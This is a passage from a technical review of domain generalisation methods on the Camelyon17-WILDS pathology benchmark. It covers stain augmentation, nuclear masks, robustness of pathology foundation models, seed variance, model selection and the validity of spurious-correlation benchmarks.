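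Gao and colleagues explain the difference by noting that some features that vary between hospitals are misleading, such as stain colour, while others are useful, such as the tumour features they link to stage. A good augmentation should randomise the misleading features and leave the useful ones alone. They call this a targeted augmentation.

They support the principle with a linear regression model that has unlimited data from each of *D* training hospitals. Let *p* be the number of features that vary between hospitals. If *D* is smaller than *p*, the expected extra loss at new hospitals, compared with the best possible linear model, satisfies

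$$\text{extra loss without augmentation} \;\geq\; C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right)$$

The constant *C* is the extra loss of a model that ignores all the hospital-dependent features, including the useful ones. With three hospitals and ten such features, a model trained in the ordinary way has an extra loss of at least 0.7*C*. More patches from the same three hospitals would not lower this bound, because they would still provide only three combinations of the features, too few to determine which features matter.

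A targeted augmentation leaves fewer features to sort out, so its extra loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D / D$, where $D$ is the number of training hospitals. But this guarantee would require about 30 hospitals even for a single useful feature, so it does not cover Camelyon17-WILDS, which has three for training. Preserving useful features could plausibly help in tumour detection, but Gao and colleagues tested this approach only on wildlife photographs and bird recordings.

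### Learning the transformations from the training hospitals

Stain colour jitter requires someone to know that hospitals differ in their dyes and to write that knowledge into a formula. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, instead trained a network to learn the differences from images.

Their image-translation network splits a patch into a description of its content and a short code for its appearance. It can then combine the same content with a new, randomly drawn code to produce the same cells with a different look. The network is trained only on patches from the three training hospitals.

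The classifier must then give nearly the same answer for both versions of each patch. Let *d* be the average difference between the two answers and γ the largest difference allowed. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ*d*, and after each step it updates the weight λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - \gamma)\right)$$

The constant η sets the step size. While the answers differ by more than the limit, λ grows and training gives more weight to making them agree. Once the difference falls below the limit, λ shrinks.

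This method reached 94.8% accuracy on the test hospital, compared with 73.3% for ERM in the same paper. Robey and colleagues attribute the gain to the translation network's ability to vary colour and brightness. When they replaced the network with standard image changes such as colour jitter and kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell but remained high. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from requiring consistent answers across different colours, whether or not the colour changes are learned.

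The method does not need a formula for stain, but it assumes that hospitals affect how tissue looks and not what the label means. It also assumes that a new hospital will differ from the training hospitals much as they differ from each other. The method worked on the test hospital even though the training hospitals apparently shared a scanner, perhaps because scanners and stains change colour in similar ways.

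### Directing the model to cell nuclei

The nuclei of cancer cells differ from those of normal cells in size, shape and arrangement, and pathologists rely on these differences. Tomar and colleagues reasoned that such features vary less between hospitals than colour and texture do. They used existing software to create a mask for every training patch, a black-and-white image showing only where the nuclei are.

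Their network processes both the patch and its mask. If *z* and *z′* are its features for the two images, *y* is the label, and *ŷ* and *ŷ′* are its two predictions, the loss is

$$L = \lVert z - z' \rVert^2 + \ell(y, \hat{y}) + \ell(y, \hat{y}')$$

The first term trains the network to represent a patch the same way it represents the patch's mask, which contains no colour or texture. Half the time, the method also blacks out everything in the patch except the nuclei, which makes the two images easier to match. The trained model needs only the ordinary patch.

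Tomar and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained ten models on each of the five hospitals and tested every model on the other four. This is harder than the WILDS split in one respect, because each model is trained on data from only one hospital.

| Method | Average accuracy, no colour augmentation | Average accuracy, with colour augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.4% | 85.5% |
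| Macenko normalisation | 73.3% | 82.4% |
| L2D (learns to generate varied training images) | 77.8% | 89.1% |
| Nuclear masks | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The colour augmentation here included random changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and slight blurring. Alone, it gave most of the improvement over ERM. Nuclear masks alone gave slightly more, and combining the two worked best. Adding masks to colour augmentation helped most when hospital 3 was the training hospital, raising accuracy from 74.8% to 90.4%.

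Further tests confirmed that the models used the nuclei. When the researchers removed the nuclei from the test images and filled the gaps with surrounding tissue, accuracy fell to chance, and the models labelled almost nothing as tumour. When they instead painted the nuclei a uniform dark colour, accuracy hardly changed. The models therefore needed the outlines and positions of the nuclei but not the texture inside them.

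This remedy builds in more knowledge about cancer than any of the others. It also needs software that can find nuclei reliably in the training images. The assumption that nuclei are enough may suit detecting metastases better than tasks that depend on other parts of the tissue.

### Unlabelled slides and pretraining

A model can also learn about variation from slides without tumour outlines. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* supplies about three million patches from such slides, including some from the test hospital.

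In self-training, a model trained on the labelled patches assigns labels to the unlabelled ones, and a new model learns from both. This can extend correct labels from easy patches to harder ones. But if the first model has learned a colour rule that reverses at the new hospital, it will assign wrong labels with high confidence, and the new model will learn from them.

Self-supervised pretraining avoids that risk because it uses no tumour labels. A typical method makes two altered copies of a patch, with different crops or colours, and trains the network to give them similar features. Researchers then train the network on the labelled patches. If the copies differ in colour, the network learns a kind of colour tolerance before this second step.

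Zamanitajeddin and colleagues compared 30 training methods on the Camelyon17-WILDS patches and two other pathology tasks, in 7,560 training runs. Self-supervised pretraining and stain augmentation consistently did best. The self-supervised network had been pretrained on 19 million patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American archive of tumour samples, but on none from the Dutch test hospitals. The other methods started from networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Part of the self-supervised network's advantage may therefore come from its broad training on tissue images rather than from any particular tolerance of new hospitals.

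Pretraining on a large enough scale works even without a focus on pathology. Gao and colleagues took CLIP, OpenAI's large general-purpose model trained on images and their captions, and fine-tuned it on the labelled WILDS patches. It reached 96.0% on the test hospital without colour augmentation and 97.1% with stain colour jitter. This gain of about one point was much smaller than the 25 points that jitter added for the small network trained from scratch. The two networks also differ in size, design and input resolution, so pretraining does not explain the whole difference between the small network's 65.2% and CLIP's 96.0%.

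Some methods use unlabelled patches only once the model is in use at a new hospital. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of these methods. They trained models on an earlier set of lymph-node patches, then adapted the models separately to each of the five CAMELYON17 hospitals, using 15,000 patches per hospital. They also included a dataset of bowel tissue.

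One of the simplest methods takes the averages used to standardise a network's internal signals and replaces them with averages from the new hospital. Others adjust a few parameters to make the model's answers more confident. Pooled over both datasets, 13 of the 16 methods changed the area under the ROC curve by no more than 0.002, and the other three lowered it by between 0.016 and 0.134. These methods seem to offer little on such tasks, although the pooled figures could hide a gain at a particular hospital. The area under the curve also depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it would not show any benefit from correcting a shift in all of them.

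### What a gain from handling colour shows

The gains below come from two set-ups, so only rows with the same number of training hospitals are roughly comparable. Even then, the ERM scores differ between papers, partly because results on this test hospital vary so much from seed to seed.

| Remedy | What it assumes about a new hospital | Training hospitals | Accuracy without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
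| Macenko normalisation (Tomar and colleagues) | A template can replace its dye colours | One | 62.4% → 73.3% |
| General colour augmentation (Tomar and colleagues) | Its colours, brightness and focus may differ | One | 62.4% → 85.5% |
| Nuclear masks (Tomar and colleagues) | Its nuclei have familiar shapes and positions | One | 62.4% → 89.2% |
| Stain colour jitter (Gao and colleagues) | It has more or less of each dye | Three | 65.2% → 90.5% |
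| Learned transformations (Robey and colleagues) | It differs as the training hospitals differ | Three | 73.3% → 94.8% |

All five remedies make a model less dependent on colour, though nuclear masks do so indirectly, by tying the network's features to a colourless image. Since handling colour closes most of the gap, a high score on Camelyon17-WILDS is good evidence that a model tolerates changes of colour, but much weaker evidence that the model, or the method behind it, would tolerate other kinds of change.

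Gao and colleagues, for example, applied the same principle to three tasks but needed different knowledge for each. Stain colour jitter worked for tissue, but for wildlife camera images they had to paste the animals onto backgrounds from other cameras, and for bird calls they mixed recordings from the same region.

Earlier work on the same slides also influenced the choice of stain colour jitter. Tellez and colleagues had already shown that this family of colour changes works on the 50 slides that WILDS uses, including those from the test hospital. Gao and colleagues did not train on the test patches, but they could pick a method that had already worked on those slides. A developer facing a new kind of variation would not have that advantage.

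Colour augmentation makes sense in any real tumour detector. Laboratories know that stains vary, and pathologists learn to disregard the tint, so there is no reason to make a model learn this from three hospitals' slides. Koh and colleagues accept this argument, which is why they gave specialised methods their own leaderboard track. A gain in colour tolerance is still not evidence of general robustness.

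Models trained to tolerate colour differences still lose accuracy on other tissue. Tomar and colleagues tested theirs on 151 slides of breast cancer taken from the original tumour instead of the lymph nodes. With nuclear masks and colour augmentation, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 78.8% on these slides and to 70.6% on tumours from six other organs. With colour augmentation alone, it fell from 85.5% to 71.7% and 65.6%, respectively.

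The ranking of these two methods stayed the same, so the gain from masks was not limited to CAMELYON17. But both methods lost far more accuracy on new tissue than they had gained from masks on new hospitals. Tomar and colleagues suggest this is because epithelial cells, which line organs and ducts, are almost certainly cancer in a lymph node but may be harmless in breast tissue. A model can learn that epithelial cells mean tumour and be right nearly always on Camelyon17-WILDS, whatever the stain. Some of the drop may also come from different annotators outlining tumours differently.

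### The hospital signal in pathology foundation models

Several studies have examined the features of pathology foundation models to test whether training on so many slides makes the models insensitive to the hospital, as one might expect. Developers usually train a small classifier on these features, so the classifier can also use any information about the hospital that they contain.

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong and colleagues examined ten publicly available models. They introduced a robustness index, which compares the influence of biology, such as tissue and cancer type, with the influence of the medical centre. A value above one means that biology has more influence, and only one model scored above one, by a small margin. The models' features predicted the medical centre more accurately than they predicted tissue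 or cancer type.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, identifies Virchow2 as the exception. It also reports from the same study that the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the models.

Information about the centre does no harm if the classifier does not use it. Networks trained on Waterbirds also encode the background, but a new last layer can give it less weight. However, de Jong and colleagues found that classifiers tended to confuse an image with images of a different cancer type from the same centre, so information about the centre was affecting their predictions.

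The risk is greatest when some cancer types come mainly from certain centres, because the centre then helps predict the label. The labels in Camelyon17-WILDS are balanced, so knowing the hospital does not help in this way, but a classifier can still fail if a new hospital's features fall outside the range it has learned.

Kömen and colleagues (2025) introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark for this problem. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes it as covering 28 biological classes from 34 centres, with slides from CAMELYON, The Cancer Genome Atlas and a third set. Its robustness index is based on which images lie close together in a model's feature space. The features mainly reflect biology if a tumour patch's nearest neighbours are tumour patches from other hospitals, and mainly reflect the hospital if they are normal patches from the same hospital.

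Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. The researchers then combined stain normalisation with a correction meant to remove differences between centres from the features, but accuracy still dropped from one centre to another. Either the corrections were incomplete, or the centres differ in ways that neither correction addresses.

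*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a different measure and applies it to 20 models on three benchmarks. The models' rankings were similar across the benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90, so a model's relative robustness does not seem to depend much on which one researchers use.

Developers can reduce the hospital signal after pretraining, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports one method. Contrastive training moves the features of matching images closer together and those of other images further apart. Fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, bringing most models towards about 0.9. The largest single-dataset gains were on CAMELYON. The features still separated the biological classes nearly as well as before,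 so the models had not become robust just by discarding information.

The large gains on CAMELYON fit the earlier evidence that colour and scanner account for much of the difference between its hospitals. They also raise the same question as stain colour jitter, because the method targets two known sources of variation and removing them raises the index.

A robustness index cannot be converted into an accuracy on an unseen hospital. A model with a low index may still detect tumours well if the classifier on top relies on the right features, and a high index does not guarantee good features for tumours. Gao and colleagues obtained 97.1% accuracy from CLIP on the WILDS test hospital, which is a useful comparison for pathology models. That leaves about 2,500 errors among 85,054 patches, and some of these errors are probably on tumour edges, where the label itself is debatable. A pathology model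 could therefore improve on CLIP by at most 2.9 points on this test, however little its features depended on the hospital.

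## Why Camelyon17-WILDS scores vary, and how models are selected

Two networks trained on Camelyon17-WILDS with the same method and settings but different seeds can differ by 10 points or more at the test hospital. The seed fixes the network's starting parameters and the order of the training patches. This variation makes it hard to tell a better method from a lucky seed, or to decide which of several trained networks to use.

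### The first baselines

Koh and colleagues trained networks with four methods, using ten seeds for each. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Method | Test | OOD validation | ID validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3% (6.4) | 84.9% (3.1) | 93.2% (5.2) |
| Group DRO | 68.4% (7.3) | 85.5% (2.2) | 93.7% (5.2) |
| IRM | 64.2% (8.1) | 86.2% (1.4) | 91.6% (7.7) |
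| CORAL | 59.5% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 95.4% (3.6) |

ERM's scores on Camelyon17-WILDS have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so about a third of runs should score below 64% or above 77%. The next largest standard deviation for ERM among the WILDS datasets scored in percentages is 3.6 points. Even the average of ten runs is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 75%.

CORAL is designed to give the network's features the same distribution at every training hospital. It adds a penalty to the loss when the features' averages, or the correlations between features, differ from one hospital to another. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) allows the distributions to differ, but penalises features for which the best last layer would differ between hospitals. Group DRO treats each training hospital as a group and concentrates training on the one with the highest loss.

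CORAL, IRM and group DRO all scored lower than ERM. CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points is more than three times its standard error of 3.2, so it is probably real. IRM's deficit of 6.1 points is a little under two standard errors, and group DRO's deficit of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance.

Koh and colleagues tried several strengths for the CORAL and IRM penalties and kept the one that gave the best accuracy at the validation hospital. For both, this was the weakest strength they tried.

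### Where the errors come from

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, look for the reason inside the network. They keep a trained network's features fixed, refit the last layer in different ways, and compare four error rates:

- $e'_0$ is the network's error at the training hospitals.
- $e'_1$ is the error at the new hospital with a last layer fitted to that hospital's own labels.
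- $e'_2$ is the error at the new hospital with a single last layer fitted to all the hospitals together.
- $e'_3$ is the error at the new hospital with the network's original last layer, which is the ordinary test error.

The test error is then a sum of four parts:

$$e'_3 = e'_0 + (e'_1 - e'_0) + (e'_2 - e'_1) + (e'_3 - e'_2)$$

Suppose the four error rates are 2%, 12%, 15% and 29%. The network fails to fit 2% of the training data. Another 10 points come from features that do not separate tumour from normal tissue at the new hospital, whatever last layer is used. A further 3 points arise because the new hospital needs a different last layer from the other hospitals. The remaining 14 points arise because training did not find a last layer that works at every hospital, although one exists.

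On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer removed most of the errors on the worst group, so the features were good enough to classify that group. On Camelyon17-WILDS, Galstyan and colleagues found that, for networks that did well, the largest part of the error came from features that separated the classes poorly. Refitting the last layer cannot fix this, because the features no longer hold the necessary information in a usable form.

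They also measured how easily a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the features. This did not correlate with the error at the new hospital, which weakens the case for CORAL, a method designed to make hospitals hard to tell apart. Early in training, the hospitals were easy to tell apart, and much of the error at the test hospital came from the last layer. As training went on, the features from different hospitals became more alike, but they separated tumor from normal tissue less well and more erratically at the new hospitals. This happened even with ERM, which does not penalize differences between hospitals.

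One possible explanation is that a network can make the three training hospitals look alike by discarding whatever differs between them, including some signs of tumour that it would need at the test hospital. Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear. IRM may fail for a simpler reason. When a network classifies nearly every training patch correctly, the same final layer already works for all three hospitals, so IRM's penalty has little left to correct.

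The researchers froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, so that its features would not deteriorate, and trained only a final layer on the tissue patches.

| Features | Method | Error at validation hospital | Error at test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from random parameters | ERM | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Frozen | ERM | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Frozen | ERM without L2 penalty | 9.7% | 7.0% |
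| Frozen | Group DRO | 14.0% | 7.8% |
| Frozen | IRM | 14.7% | 8.1% |

ERM's test error was about three quarters lower with frozen pretrained features, while the choice of training method changed it by about one point. The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because the first row used a DenseNet-121 without pretraining. A better control would be a ResNet-50 with the same pretraining and all layers trained on the patches. Galstyan and colleagues also acknowledge that they looked at the test hospital during their analysis, before choosing this experiment.

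The frozen features reverse which of the two unseen hospitals is harder. In most of these runs, models made about half as many errors on the test hospital as on the validation hospital, even though the test hospital was selected because its patches looked the most unusual. A hospital's difficulty therefore depends on the network's features as well as on the slides.

### The control with one test-hospital slide

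When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The rise is about three times its standard error, so differences between seeds are unlikely to explain it. The added slide supplied roughly 5,000 patches, less than 2% of the training data, and should have made little difference if the tissue itself had been the main obstacle.

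The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy at the test hospital comes from the shift. Koh and colleagues think 82.9% probably underestimates the accuracy a network could reach with more data from this hospital. That figure is 10 points below the ID validation accuracy, and the gap could be due to either harder tissue or too few training slides from the test hospital. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training a network mostly on the test hospital's slides, but only ten of them have tumour outlines.

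They also tried only one slide, picked at random. One with a more typical stain or a larger tumour might have helped more, and another might have helped less. The standard deviation across seeds rose from 6.3 to 9.8 points, so the extra slide seems to have helped some networks much more than others.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of seeds needed to detect a difference between two methods. Let σ be the standard deviation across seeds, assumed equal for both methods, and Δ the true difference between their average scores. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

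$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With ERM's σ of 6.4 points, the formula gives these values:

| True difference | Seeds per method |
|---|---|
| 8 points | 10 |
| 5 points | 26 |
| 3 points | 71 |
| 1 point | 640 |

With the ten seeds that the leaderboard requires, the smallest detectable difference is therefore about 8 points, or 8.5 with a correction for small samples. With three seeds, the usual number for WILDS datasets, the formula gives about 15 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take 142 training runs in all, which is about 12 days on one graphics processor at two hours a run.

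Small studies also exaggerate the gains they find. With ten seeds per method, a difference has to be about 6 points to be statistically significant. If a method's true advantage is 3 points, any significant gain measured with ten seeds will be at least twice the true one.

The value of σ is uncertain. A standard deviation of 6.4 across ten runs is compatible with a true value from about 4.4 to 11.7. If σ were 12, ten seeds would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more.

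Seed noise is far too small to explain large gains. In the study by Gao and colleagues, for example, stain colour jitter raised accuracy by 25 points over 20 seeds. The reported gains from general-purpose methods are often only a few points, which makes them harder to distinguish from seed noise.

More seeds give a more precise average for the ten test slides, but the uncertainty about other slides and other hospitals stays the same.

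### Fish as an example

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, introduced a method called Fish. A hospital's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the loss on that hospital's patches fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. If two hospitals' gradients, $G_i$ and $G_j$, point in similar directions, their inner product is positive and a step that helps one hospital also helps the other. If they point in opposing directions, the network is probably learning something specific to one hospital. The researchers therefore want to minimise

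$$L_{\text{ERM}} - \gamma \,\overline{G_i \cdot G_j}$$

where the bar means the average over all pairs of training hospitals and γ sets how much agreement counts.

Minimising this directly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation in a large network. Fish approximates it with ordinary training steps. It copies the network and updates the copy on a batch from each hospital in turn, in random order. It then moves the original network part of the way towards the copy. Shi and colleagues prove that, for small steps, this update equals an ordinary ERM step plus a step that increases the agreement between gradients.

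*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* uses ten seeds on Camelyon17-WILDS. In its main results, Fish scores 74.7% on the test hospital, compared with 70.3% for the ERM baseline of Koh and colleagues and 70.5% for the paper's own ERM runs. The paper gives the standard deviation for Fish as 0.07, which is probably a fraction, meaning 7 points. If so, the 4.4-point gain over the published baseline has a standard error of 3.0 points and would have to exceed about 6.3 points to be significant. If 0.07 means 0.07 points, the gain would still have to exceed 4.6 points, because the ERM score varies so much.

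The appendix gives a higher score for Fish, 79.5% with a standard deviation of 6.0. This is 9.0 points above the researchers' own ERM runs, which had a standard deviation of 12.1, but just short of the roughly 9.2 points needed for significance. Fish may well be better than ERM on this dataset, but ten seeds are too few to tell. If its true advantage were 4.4 points, ten seeds per method would be enough to detect it only about a third of the time.

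Any gain from Fish may also not come from gradient matching alone. On this dataset, Fish starts from a network partly trained with ERM, and Shi and colleagues found that it worked best when the ERM stage had not converged. On five other datasets, they tested whether grouping batches by domain matters by forming the batches at random instead. The same test on Camelyon17-WILDS would help show whether any gain there comes from matching gradients across hospitals.

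### Choosing a network without the test hospital

Developers have to choose a learning rate, a penalty strength and a stopping point before they see the test results. Koh and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and L2 penalty for ERM, training for five epochs each time. They chose the combination and epoch with the highest accuracy at the validation hospital, then repeated the selection with patches from the training hospitals.

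| Validation data used for selection | ID validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals (ID) | 98.7% (0.1) | 65.8% (4.9) |
| Validation hospital (OOD) | 93.2% (5.2) | 70.3% (6.4) |

Selecting on the validation hospital gave a test score 4.5 points higher, though this difference is less than two standard errors. It also made accuracy at the training hospitals lower and far more variable. In some runs, the epoch with the best score at the validation hospital must have had a poor score at the training hospitals.

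The choice of validation data also changes the apparent size of the shift. For the same data and training method, the gap between ID and test accuracy is 23 points with OOD selection and 33 points with ID selection. A paper may therefore report a smaller gap only because it selected its models differently.

Validating on ID patches requires no extra hospital, but nearly all networks score highly on them, so the scores are a poor guide to which networks will transfer. Validating on a separate hospital tests transfer directly, but only to that hospital. Koh and colleagues found that OOD selection worked as well as or better than ID selection on the WILDS datasets they compared. They note that earlier work on DomainBed, another collection of domain generalisation datasets, had found the opposite.

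Galstyan and colleagues compared accuracy at the validation and test hospitals of Camelyon17-WILDS after every epoch of training and found practically no correlation. The ranking of the original baselines also reverses between the two hospitals. ERM has the lowest average accuracy at the validation hospital and the highest at the test hospital, while CORAL ties for first at the validation hospital and comes last at the test hospital. The validation scores are too close together for their order to mean much, but someone choosing a method by them would have had no reason to pick ERM.

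Fish shows the same pattern. In the appendix to Shi and colleagues' paper, it scores lower than their ERM runs at the validation hospital (82.5% versus 84.1%) but 9 points higher at the test hospital.

Koh and colleagues plotted validation and test accuracy for networks that differed only in random seed, and test accuracy varied far more. Early stopping accounts for part of this difference. It keeps the epoch with the best validation score, which pushes every run's validation score towards the top of its range and makes those scores similar. Test scores are not selected this way, so they keep their full spread.

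They conclude that some combinations of settings and seed do well at both familiar and new hospitals, but that nobody can reliably identify them using only the training and validation data. The average over seeds describes what a developer should expect from a method, because the developer would not have known to choose the network from the best seed.

Choosing models by test accuracy would badly inflate the scores. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who ran ERM with ten seeds and reported only the best result would expect a score of about 80%, higher than both published figures for Fish.

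Another option is to hold out each training hospital in turn, train on the other two, and choose the settings that work best on average. This would test transfer to three more hospitals, though each network would train on only two. The three training hospitals apparently used the same scanner, so this method would also do little to identify settings that work well with a new scanner.

### In-distribution accuracy as a guide

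On many other datasets, choosing the network with the highest ID accuracy works well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. They scaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which spreads out values close to 0% and 100%. On several datasets, the models then lay almost exactly on a straight line.

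R² measures how well the line fits, as the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that it accounts for. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, R² was 0.997 when the OOD data was a newly collected version of the dataset. It was 0.984 on the WILDS satellite images but only 0.40 on Camelyon17-WILDS. Among Camelyon17-WILDS models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%.

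The researchers then varied how they trained the networks:

| Training on Camelyon17-WILDS | R², single runs | R², averages over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| From random parameters, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Same, stopped early on ID validation | – | 0.77 |
| Same, stopped early on OOD validation | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes | 0.77 | 0.95 |

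If seeds were the only cause of the scatter, averaging over ten seeds should have brought the points much closer to the line, but in the first row it made no difference. Types of network must therefore differ consistently at the test hospital in ways that their ID accuracy does not predict.

Random colour changes removed most of the scatter, and averaging over seeds then removed most of the rest. This suggests that the consistent differences came largely from how much each type of network relied on colour. Miller and colleagues caution that all the networks trained with colour changes had high ID accuracy, so the same line might not hold for weaker ones. A narrow range of ID accuracy can also lower R², which may partly explain the very low values with pretraining.

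They suggest that the scores scatter because the patches come from very few slides. They tested this on photographs of aeroplanes and cats, making thousands of altered copies of a handful of originals per class to produce a large test set with little independent information. The straight line fitted very poorly with one or two originals per class but well with hundreds, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training data had much less effect, so the ten test slides in Camelyon17-WILDS may matter more than the thirty training slides.

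The number of slides can't be the whole explanation, because colour augmentation tightened the relationship without adding slides. The two findings are consistent if relying on colour makes a network's errors on the same slide correlated. Such a network may get most of a darkly stained slide wrong, and with only ten slides, one such failure shifts the overall score. Errors are more scattered when a network is less sensitive to the stain, so they average out over thousands of patches.

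Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of when a straight line should appear. Suppose each class forms a round cloud of points, and the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier in many dimensions, the accuracies before and after the shift then satisfy approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

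If α/γ is 0.7, every classifier with 95% ID accuracy should have about 87.5% OOD accuracy. This relationship may not hold when the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. In a test with noisy photographs, R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images and 0.44 when it did not. A new stain changes some colours much more than others, so it could plausibly weaken the relationship too, but the researchers did not test this on tissue.

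Galstyan and colleagues later found that the part of the error due to poor separation varied greatly during training and between seeds, but only after the hospitals had become hard to tell apart in the network's features. Two networks can thus fit the training hospitals equally well and still differ in how much useful information they keep about a new one. This variation makes it harder to select a model, but a test whose results always followed ID accuracy would add little information about robustness.

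### Seeds and splits in published comparisons

Researchers do not follow the benchmark's rules consistently. Shi and colleagues used 10 seeds and the WILDS selection procedure, and Gao and colleagues used 20 seeds with the official hospitals. Galstyan and colleagues also kept the official hospitals but used the model from the last epoch of each run. They report their frozen-feature results without standard deviations, so differences of a few tenths of a point between methods in those results are hard to interpret.

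Other studies use the same slides for a different test. Tomar and colleagues trained on one hospital at a time, Koyun split each hospital's patches at random, and Bahumanya and colleagues trained on other slides. These designs suit their authors' questions, but their scores should not be ranked with results from the official split.

Baseline scores can also come from different releases of WILDS. Shi and colleagues say they used the first version, and that a later one had slightly different splits. Their appendix lists a benchmark score of 73.3% for standard training (ERM), with a standard deviation of 9.9, while their main results list 70.3%. This 3-point difference is as large as many of the gains reported for new methods.

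## Whether the benchmarks agree with each other and with similar tests

Researchers often choose a method for a new problem by its scores on benchmarks such as Waterbirds. This makes sense only if methods that do well on one benchmark also do well on others that test the same thing.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published scores and found that benchmarks often disagree. The best method on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting, was second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of animals, plants and objects in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Across all methods, worst-group accuracies on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Scores vary about as much on Waterbirds (a standard deviation of 6.2 points) as on NICO++ (5.8 points), so saturation does not explain the negative correlation.

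### How solid the reversal is

The scores came from SubpopBench, which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Change is Hard*. They ran it under several assumptions about which images have labels for the spurious attribute, and the reversal depends on the assumption. When neither the training nor the validation images have such labels, deep feature reweighting scores highest on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%). Across the 17 methods in that setting, the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.39, but it drops to −0.12 without deep feature reweighting.

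That method's 11.5-point lead over the next best on Waterbirds may be partly due to the dataset. The method normally refits the last layer on validation images, and in Waterbirds, balancing those images by bird type also balances the groups.

Scores on NICO++ are imprecise too. Its 60 classes and six contexts give up to 360 groups, averaging about 49 test images each. At 35% accuracy, the standard error for a group of that size is 6.8 points, which is more than the standard deviation between methods. The worst group is probably even smaller, since two methods scored 33.3% in all three of their runs and another scored 25.0% in all three, which would be unlikely in a large group.

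NICO++ also poses a different problem. Yang and colleagues list the kinds of shift in each dataset, and they do not list spurious correlation for NICO++. Its main difficulty is that some combinations of class and context are rare or missing in the training data. The name also refers to more than one test. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a version with only foxes and wolves, and tests on two contexts that never occur in training.

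### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet.

- *ERM failure*: a model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
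- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. A common choice is mutual information, which measures how strongly the attribute and the label go together. On a normalised scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly related), the Waterbirds training set scores about 0.67. It would still score 0.67 if random noise replaced every background, although a network could then learn nothing from the backgrounds. Bell and colleagues wanted a measure that also reflects how easily a network can recognise the attribute and how hard the intended task is, so they compare two trained networks:

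$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}$ are the images and correct labels of the worst test group. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is a network trained with ERM, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same kind of network trained with extra weight on images from small groups. K measures how much more probable the correct labels are under the reweighted network than under the ERM network.

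If the ERM network gives the correct label for a typical waterbird on land a probability of 0.2 and the reweighted network gives it 0.75, the ratio is 3.75 and its natural logarithm is 1.32, the K of Waterbirds. This example treats K as an average per image, as the size of the published values suggests. A K near zero means that reweighting makes little difference, and a negative K means that reweighting makes the worst group's correct labels less probable.

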